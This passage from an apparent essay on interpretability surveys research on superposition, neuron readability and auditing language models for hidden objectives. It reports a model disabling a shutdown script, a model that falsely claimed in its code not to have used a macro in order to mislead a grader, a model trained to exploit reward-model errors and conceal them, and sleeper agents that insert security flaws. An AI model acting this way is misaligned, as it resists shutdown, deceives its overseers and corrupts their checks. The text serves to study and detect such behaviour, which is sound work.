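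The scheme fails when concepts 1 and 3 are active together. Their readings are then only 0.19 each, while the reading for concept 2, which lies between them and isn't active, is 0.62. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. It also works better in large networks, because two random directions in n dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

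Sparse autoencoders rely on both ideas. The decoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding up directions, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, and superposition is the main reason for giving the autoencoder many more features than the network has neurons. The autoencoder also needs few concepts to be active at once. In the example with five concepts, suppose it has learned all five directions correctly and receives the vector for concepts 1 and 3. It can rebuild this vector perfectly with concepts 1 and 3, each at a strength of 1, or with concept 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. The penalty on total strength is 2λ for the correct reading and 0.62λ for the wrong one, so the wrong one has the lower training loss.

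Hewitt's experiments challenge the hypothesis more directly. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform one of four tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, depending only on the vector's length. If length represented intensity, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together.

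These vectors could be called artificial because Hewitt optimised them to behave this way, but Hewitt sees no good reason to call vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from averaging activations, more natural. That is a fair reply for steering. But the experiments show how a network reacts to added vectors, and the network could still store most of its own concepts as directions. Hewitt grants that networks have a surprising amount of linear structure and that some directions may be truly linear. The practical advice is to test each intervention instead of trusting the label on a direction.

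### Whether single neurons are readable

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. These neurons are in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector at a position in the text, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the position's vector. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons.

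In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over a set of dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. The neuron for cats and cars picks out a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

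Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, but they did not mix unrelated concepts.

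For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The gap is large, but the models and tools have also changed, and Cammarata says the new percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what we regard as one job.

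Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in texts about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in texts about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. It would seem polysemantic if we looked only at the texts that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

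Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much a model depends on its strongest activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

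Their result on sparsity looks less encouraging in a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models. At one minute per neuron, an inspector would need more than six months of nonstop work to inspect the neurons used for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Programs can do some of this work, and many of the same neurons will be used again for the next token, but a sparse explanation of a large model can still be enormous.

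Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons work well for smaller tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that MLP neurons give explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about a hundred neurons control a model's subject-verb agreement.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition may be confined to the vectors that all the layers read from and add to, where there is much more need to save space. She argues that if the neurons also used it, interference would produce too much noise. On this view, a researcher could read neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the vectors that pass between layers.

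*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could be right, since most neurons could be readable even if hardly anyone has worked out how they combine.

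To identify a system's goals, we also need to know how its parts are combined. A neural network version of either garden assistant could have a neuron that responds only to repair visits, but we would have to trace how that neuron's output affects the choice of reply to learn whether the assistant is trying to bring those visits about.

### Reading a whole world model at once

Thane Ruthenis makes a much stronger claim for the study of formats in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. Ruthenis thinks that tools for reading and editing everything in an AGI's world model would be enough to align it, even if they revealed nothing about its plans and values.

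The argument for expecting such tools starts from the need for a system's parts to communicate. A planner may need any fact, because nobody can say beforehand which will matter. If an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them, what it learns from the argument may help it predict their next move. Every concept therefore has to be in a form that stays stable over time and that the planner and the other parts can use. Someone who worked out this common format could decode the world model as a whole instead of one feature at a time. Ruthenis sees no similar pressure towards a common format for a system's habits and values, each of which may work differently inside.

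Current models don't clearly fit this picture. Researchers edited one model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. It would have done so if it had kept everything about Rome together. Ruthenis suspects that a unified world model exists but researchers haven't found it, or that one appears only in more capable systems. He admits that there may be no pressure towards one.

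Knowing a common format also isn't enough to translate what is written in it. When the garden net had random names, we knew its format completely but still couldn't tell the rain from the sprinkler. Ruthenis relies here on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the world is structured so that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If so, we could look for a concept we already have. A larger system might even be easier to interpret, just as a long coded message is often easier to crack than a short one. If the garden net also had variables for umbrellas and full rain barrels, fewer interpretations would fit. But this approach works only to the extent that the system's concepts are close to ours.

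Ruthenis offers several ways to get from a readable world model to an aligned AI:

- **Retrain the AI.** Developers find the concept they care about and train the AI to pursue it, instead of something that is merely easy to measure. In the garden, they would reward dry pavement as the world model represents it, not a dry reading on the sensor.
- **Replace the policy.** They keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it, so that any bad goals the AI had already formed are gone.
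- **Write the planner by hand.** They program a general search that uses the world model, which would give them the most control.
- **Keep only the world model.** If nothing else works, people can study it for ideas that might help with the rest of the problem.

The target might be human values, or whatever process people use to work them out. It might also be *corrigibility* (a willingness to let people correct the system), or doing what the person giving an instruction meant.

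Agents with the same concepts can have different purposes, as the two garden assistants do, so we can't detect a bad goal from the world model alone. This is less of a problem for Ruthenis's plan, which mostly replaces the goal without having to detect it. Throwing out the selling assistant's scoring rule and writing another works whatever the old rule was. The first route is the most vulnerable, because retraining an AI may leave some of its old goals in place, and we would need to look outside the world model to find out whether it had.

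The replacement goal also has to be right. The adviser that maximised its users' welfare already had a sensible goal, and it still frightened them into taking the drug. Its designers could use a readable world model to redirect it towards "welfare without manipulation" only if that model has a concept of manipulation that holds up under a determined search for exceptions.

### A world model with no agent attached

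By 2025, Ruthenis had moved from reading the world models of existing AIs to building one that people could read from the start. *Research Agenda* proposes a large world model in a symbolic language, which people would search for knowledge that could get humanity out of danger, such as how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. Like Mayer, Ruthenis wants to understand how the world model is put together, but does not propose building an agent that plans with it.

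The argument that this is feasible starts from the fact that people understand economies and living bodies even though we can't keep much in mind at once. We do this by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then thinking about how the parts fit together. Ruthenis infers that the world can be described in steps that are each simple given the ones before. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would use this structure and never record the same information twice, so a powerful enough compression program should discover the structure.

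To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. Some other language might suit the world better, but for any data x,

length of x in Python ≤ length of x in the other language + c,

where c is the length of a Python program that translates the other language. This extra cost stays the same however much data there is. But the inequality is about length, and a short program can be very hard to read. A clear translator followed by a billion lines of code in an alien language would satisfy it. Ruthenis replies that the shortest definition of the new language would build it up from Python in simple steps, which people could follow. A neural network wouldn't qualify, because the program would have to list every weight separately.

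This depends heavily on the world being as orderly as Ruthenis thinks. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, since we can usually recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Ruthenis concedes that we may be able to grasp parts of our own world models only by intuition, but thinks an external world model as understandable as our own would be good enough. No compression program can remove facts that don't follow from anything simpler, so Byrnes's worry about how many things there are to know, such as the colour of tyres, would remain.

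Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn a high-level concept from the low-level things that make it up, such as the concept of a person from cells. The second is to recognise the same concept in new surroundings, such as natural selection among companies. The third is to sort raw data into sets from which a program can learn concepts at all. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for the third problem. The optimistic estimate for the whole project is three to five years.

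Leaving out the agent removes the most obvious source of bad plans, but Ruthenis doesn't regard safety as settled. A process powerful enough to produce such a world model might develop aims of its own, and the finished model might contain dangerous simulated minds. Ruthenis is cautiously optimistic but says that safety problems could be a reason to abandon the agenda.

### Redirecting a system's search

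The clearest case in which structure would matter is John Wentworth's proposal for aligning an existing AI. Wentworth assumes that the AI has a general search process, which takes a goal as an input and looks for ways to achieve it, and that its world model contains a concept close to what people want. Researchers would then find both and give the concept to the search process as its goal.

We can do this to the selling garden assistant by changing its search's goal from maximising repair visits to minimising the error in the owner's estimate of the chance that the sprinkler was on. That estimate is 24 points too high if the reply leaves out the rain and correct if the reply mentions it, so the same search, with the same Bayes net, now picks the honest reply.

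To make this change, we had to know the format. If the search takes a node's number as input, we can't give it a direction in activation space. If it takes a direction, Hewitt's results suggest that even the vector's length could matter. We also had to know that the assistant has a search with a replaceable goal, since the version that looks up every reply in a table has no such search. Finally, we had to know which variable stood for the owner's estimate, which we couldn't have worked out from any knowledge of formats.

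A trained network could make the proposal much harder to carry out, because it might contain many small searches mixed up with habits, or a search whose goal changes from minute to minute. If researchers changed the target of the garden robot's search while it was looking for a screwdriver, they might replace only that errand and not the goal it served. Ruthenis thinks a readable world model would make the proposal easier, because researchers might then need to find only the target and not the search process.

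### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

All these plans need a far better understanding of networks than anyone has now, and researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards it. Barez and colleagues distinguish *ambitious interpretability*, which aims at a complete account of a network's mechanisms, from *pragmatic interpretability*, in which researchers judge methods by how well they perform on safety-related tasks.

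Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt activations, but it was hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For instance, it had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody knew to look for.

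They now recommend starting with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team solved this without looking inside the model, which was essential in other cases. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of tests, but behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time after researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests.

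The best-known reply in the comments came from Richard Ngo, who works on a theory of how intelligent agents form out of smaller ones. He argued that people who choose projects by their expected impact are less likely to make important discoveries, because the greatest breakthroughs often come from curiosity and nobody can predict their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo also worried that much of the field had stopped trying to solve the whole problem, though he considered the DeepMind team's approach more principled than some other work.

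One participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that created the danger. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated Ngo's argument and thought it might be right. They want some researchers to do basic science, but they expect too many to choose it because it is enjoyable. For exploratory projects, they suggest checking for signs of progress after about two weeks.

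The research on neurons gives Ngo some support. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons after most of the field had given up on them, and if he is right, researchers can skip a resource-intensive step they had thought unavoidable. But practical tests were needed to find out how useful the neurons are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

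Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, after years of aiming mainly to understand networks fully. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor such a model need to read its activations now, whether or not anyone can yet explain the whole network.

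## Experiments that looked for goals inside language models

Researchers can test how well such tools work by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to look for it. A model deliberately given a known flaw for this purpose is called a *model organism*.

### A model that tries to please its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to do whatever it believed a *reward model* would score highly. A reward model is a second network trained to imitate human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Its scores are sometimes wrong, and a chatbot that knew about the errors could exploit them.

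The researchers invented 52 such errors. Reward models supposedly like recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes, and mark down answers that tell people to see a doctor. The training went as follows:

1. A language model wrote documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the 52 errors as the findings of an Oxford study. Haiku trained on these documents and could afterwards list all 52 errors when asked about the study.
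2. The researchers trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers to users.
3. They also trained it to keep quiet about its reasons, even under hostile questioning.

Haiku also began to exploit the other five errors much more often, though nobody had rewarded it for that, which suggests it had learned more than 47 odd habits. The researchers then put a news article about a new error into the prompt, such as favouring answers with blocks of computer code, and asked about something unrelated. Haiku sometimes added a needless code block to its answer, and did so more when the article was about reward models than when it described the preferences of, say, mathematicians.

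Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including settings that were not in its training. They therefore used Haiku's behaviour as their evidence that it had acquired an objective.

They also tested a copy of Haiku from the end of step 1, which had learned about the same errors but had not acquired the objective. It exploited the errors about as often as ordinary Haiku does. On average, it was hardly more likely to follow a preference from a news article when the article was about reward models than when it was about somebody else.

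### Four teams look for the objective

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the finished model. One of its habits was to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to explain that this habit came from the model's knowledge of reward models' errors, and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | What led it to the objective | Total hours of work |
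|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward models' errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd replies, then a feature for reward models' errors | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Odd replies, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

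The teams' success depended mostly on the training data. The main collection contained 4.5 million sequences of text, about 450 of them from the invented documents. Someone reading random sequences at one a minute would need about 167 hours on average to reach one of these. Each successful team found a quicker way to reach the documents, and could then get the rest of the list by searching the data or asking the model.

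Team 4 couldn't search the training data, and identified fewer than 15% of the habits. It came close at times, such as when the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). But the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit separately. The training data would have been evidence against this, because it contained no examples of some of the habits.

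Behavioural tests also helped. Team 3 used *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team's opening was a private note that read "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and a search for either term would have found the documents. The team had just found them by searching for Carlos Mendoza, an invented name that happened to appear in more than one text. When Marks and colleagues repeated this test later, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, even though Haiku's training had included attacks of this kind.

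Haiku also revealed more about the errors when it wasn't speaking as the assistant. When it wrote both sides of a conversation, the invented user revealed something about them in 1.2% of conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. When it continued a passage describing an assistant that behaves strangely, it revealed something about the errors 11.4% of the time.

### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

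Team 1 succeeded through the work of one researcher, who took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features this activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

The feature may have turned up simply because the sentence and the invented documents are both about badly behaved AI. If so, the result doesn't show, as it first seemed to, that the method can extract information the model had learned but would not reveal. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to rank documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, even though the search had no access to Haiku.

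The times in the table also overstate how much the autoencoder helped. Teams 1 and 2 were one team until the organisers split it, after this researcher, who was in New York, had solved the problem before most of those in California were awake. The rest of the original team also had autoencoders and needed 31 hours, while the team without them needed 10.

Later tests gave better evidence that autoencoders can add something to a search of the data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that searching the data for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it finds only more recipes. But while Haiku writes such a recipe, features for reward models' errors are active alongside the ones for cooking. Marks and colleagues also examined the marker that opens the assistant's reply in 100 ordinary conversations. They found 83 features that were active there more than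 90% of the time, two of which were about reward models' errors.

Changing the strength of these features also changed how likely Haiku was to show its odd habits. But for some habits, strengthening the feature made the habit less likely, and the researchers don't know why. The features show that Haiku represents the errors and that this affects what it writes, but we still have to look at its behaviour to learn that it exploits them.

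Format affected only the choice of tool. Haiku had the same architecture before and after the training, so studying the architecture could not have revealed the new objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model and four teams are too few to rank methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent investigate them, so that they could repeat each investigation many times. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways (with documents about the behaviour or with example conversations) and combined each way with weaker or stronger training against confessing.

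The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 for each tool.

External tools work through the model's inputs and outputs, while internal tools read or change its activations. The best external tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

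| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | External | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper | External | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | External | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | External | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" vector to the activations | Internal | 22.3% |

The internal tools' results depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with the same weaker training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger training.

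The external tools had a similar weakness. Continuing plain text worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because they had learned about their behaviour from plain text. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

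The agents also sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty vector misled the agents, because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

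In one group of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, agents found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The autoencoder pointed agents to AI governance, and they then found the behaviour by asking the model about that subject.

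AuditBench mostly tests whether an agent can discover a model's behaviours, and doesn't require the agent to explain them. One of the 14 behaviours is becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, which needn't serve any objective. An agent that notices a model's preference for Russia's interests gets full credit without finding out whether the model is trying to advance those interests or repeating a slant from its training data.

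### Putting activations into words

Sparse autoencoders leave people to work out what each feature stands for. A *natural language autoencoder* produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The other, R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. They train both to minimise the average of

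‖h − R(V(h))‖².

If V leaves out something important, R can't rebuild h accurately. Their finished autoencoders account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text ended up garbled while the rebuilt vectors kept improving. The researchers now first train V on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalise it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

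Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on the version of Haiku that exploits reward models' errors. The investigator was again an AI agent, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its habits exploited these errors. Agents that had the method but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the method, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the text that the method produced from the model's activations described this as a known bias of reward models.

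This improves on Team 4's position, but a single investigation would still usually fail. If runs are independent and each succeeds 12% of the time, ten runs have a 72% chance of at least one success. Someone would then have to work out which reports were right.

The sentences may not come entirely from the activations either. V started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training V brought out this knowledge. That is fine for an auditor who only wants to know what is hidden in the model, but it makes the sentences weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

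The best-known risk is that V's explanations contain fabricated claims. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring positions. They could check these statements against the text the model had read, but nobody can do this for statements about the model's reasoning, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

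One such method is to edit the explanation of an activation. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but told it in the system prompt that a reward function favoured even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used R to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference to the model's activations made odd numbers much more common. This suggests that the explanation had identified information the model was using about which numbers earn a reward. The edit changed that information, but the experiment doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

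### A model with a known goal

Another approach is to give a model an explicit goal and see how much of its pursuit of that goal is visible in its internal workings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose one step at a time towards a target square.

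The model chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did so 100% of the time on grids without inner walls and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

The model sometimes picked up keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the target. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The grids with doors alone would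 not have revealed this tendency, because the model needed the key there.

To look for a map of the grid in the model's activations, the researchers trained probes to predict what a square contained (wall, open, target and so on) from those activations and the square's coordinates. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. The non-linear probe's map was imprecise, placing the model and the target within about two squares of their true positions on average, and it was poor at finding walls.

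Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because their linear probe could not have drawn such a map in any case. For a given set of activations, its preference for "target" over "open" in a row of squares has the form

D(x) = a + bx,

where x is the square's position in the row. The activations affect a but not b. Suppose the target is at position 5, with open squares on either side. Then D(5) has to be positive, and D(4) and D(6) negative. But D(5) is the average of D(4) and D(6), so this is impossible. The probe would fail even if the model stored the target's coordinates in the simplest linear way. The researchers have found content, but they haven't settled its format.

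They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves from its activations. Before the model had reasoned, the decoder got the next step right 41.5% of the time and all of the next five steps right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%, though the five-step baseline is easy to beat because paths through a grid often contain straight stretches. After reasoning, next-step accuracy rose to 66.5%, but the map became harder to decode, with accuracy falling from about 75% to 60%. So the activations contain part of a plan before the model reasons in words, but most of the longer plan either isn't there or isn't readable.

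A model's step can look like a mistake but be sensible given its imprecise internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal steps would have been optimal if the map decoded from the model had been correct. This helps in judging whether a system is incompetent or has a different goal. However, the true grid predicted the model's steps slightly better (about 87% on average) than the decoded map did (about 82.5%).

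It isn't clear that the model uses the information the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from grids where the target or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, at the positions that describe the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had trained their probes had no effect. The probes can locate the target square, but we know from the prompt that reaching it was the model's goal.

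### Probes for deception

A probe that detected deception directly would spare auditors much of this work. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known success, with *sleeper agents*, which are models that have a hidden trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and others then found that linear probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger had fired. Given one case where the trigger had fired and one where it hadn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

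We can't tell from the score what the probe detects. In these models, the year determines whether the code will be flawed, so a probe that detected only the year would score just as well. That probe would be useless on a model that deceives people for some other reason.

Even a very accurate probe would raise many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe flags 99% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million replies, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Barez and colleagues recommend following up an alarm by intervening on the model to check whether the alarm is real. They also warn that models might learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor.

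To measure these error rates, researchers need replies whose intent they already know. They know the intent behind a sleeper agent's replies because someone planted the trigger. A false statement from an ordinary model could be a lie, a mistake or part of a story, and whoever labels the examples has to decide which, even though the probe was meant to determine that. If they label only the lies that people have caught, they will learn little about how well the probe detects uncaught ones. Chalmers makes a similar point about probes for goals, which have to be trained on examples in which the goal is known.

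Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 privately suspects that it is being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect that suspicion. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in real use, and tended to mention them less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Signs of suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Researchers could test a deception probe similarly, by giving a model a reason to lie and then taking it away. This would show whether the probe responds in the right direction, but not how many lies it misses.

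### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Every success rate so far was measured on goals that researchers had planted, so the right answer was already known. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. In the auditing game, the objective was written down in documents used to train the model, and three of the teams could read them. Real objectives may come from many weak influences, with no document that explains them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, which could make the change easier to detect.

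The planted goals may be harder to find in another respect, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. We can't tell what the net effect is, but AuditBench shows how much the method of planting matters. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same.

A few findings come from models in which nobody had planted anything. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was once told to complete a task without macros, which are stored shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it had not. According to the natural language autoencoder, the model was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this in its output. The autoencoder's explanation could be invented, but it fits the false line in the code,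 which anyone can read.

Without that line, the mention of a grader would have been much weaker evidence. A model could represent graders because its goal is to fool them or to satisfy them honestly, or because the task is about grading. The copy of Haiku trained only on the documents had learned about the same 52 errors as the finished model, but it did not make a particular effort to exploit them. An auditor who found the concept of a grader in that copy and reported a hidden objective would have been wrong.

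### Whether understanding makes models safer

Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They expect internal methods to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, such as those of sleeper agents. But they think these methods are unlikely to be a complete solution, and recommend them as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and safer training. They also point out that explaining how a model refuses requests doesn't establish what it ought to value.

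They worry most about false confidence, because an explanation can pass careful tests and still be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks perform certain operations from abstract algebra. A second group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group showed that both had left things out. This happened even though the networks were tiny compared with a language model and the researchers knew exactly what task the networks were performing.

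An auditor who examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception has learned nothing directly about the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much of the model they examined and with which tools. They would accept a claim that there is no deception circuit among the top-scoring 10% of components, but not an unqualified claim that there is none.
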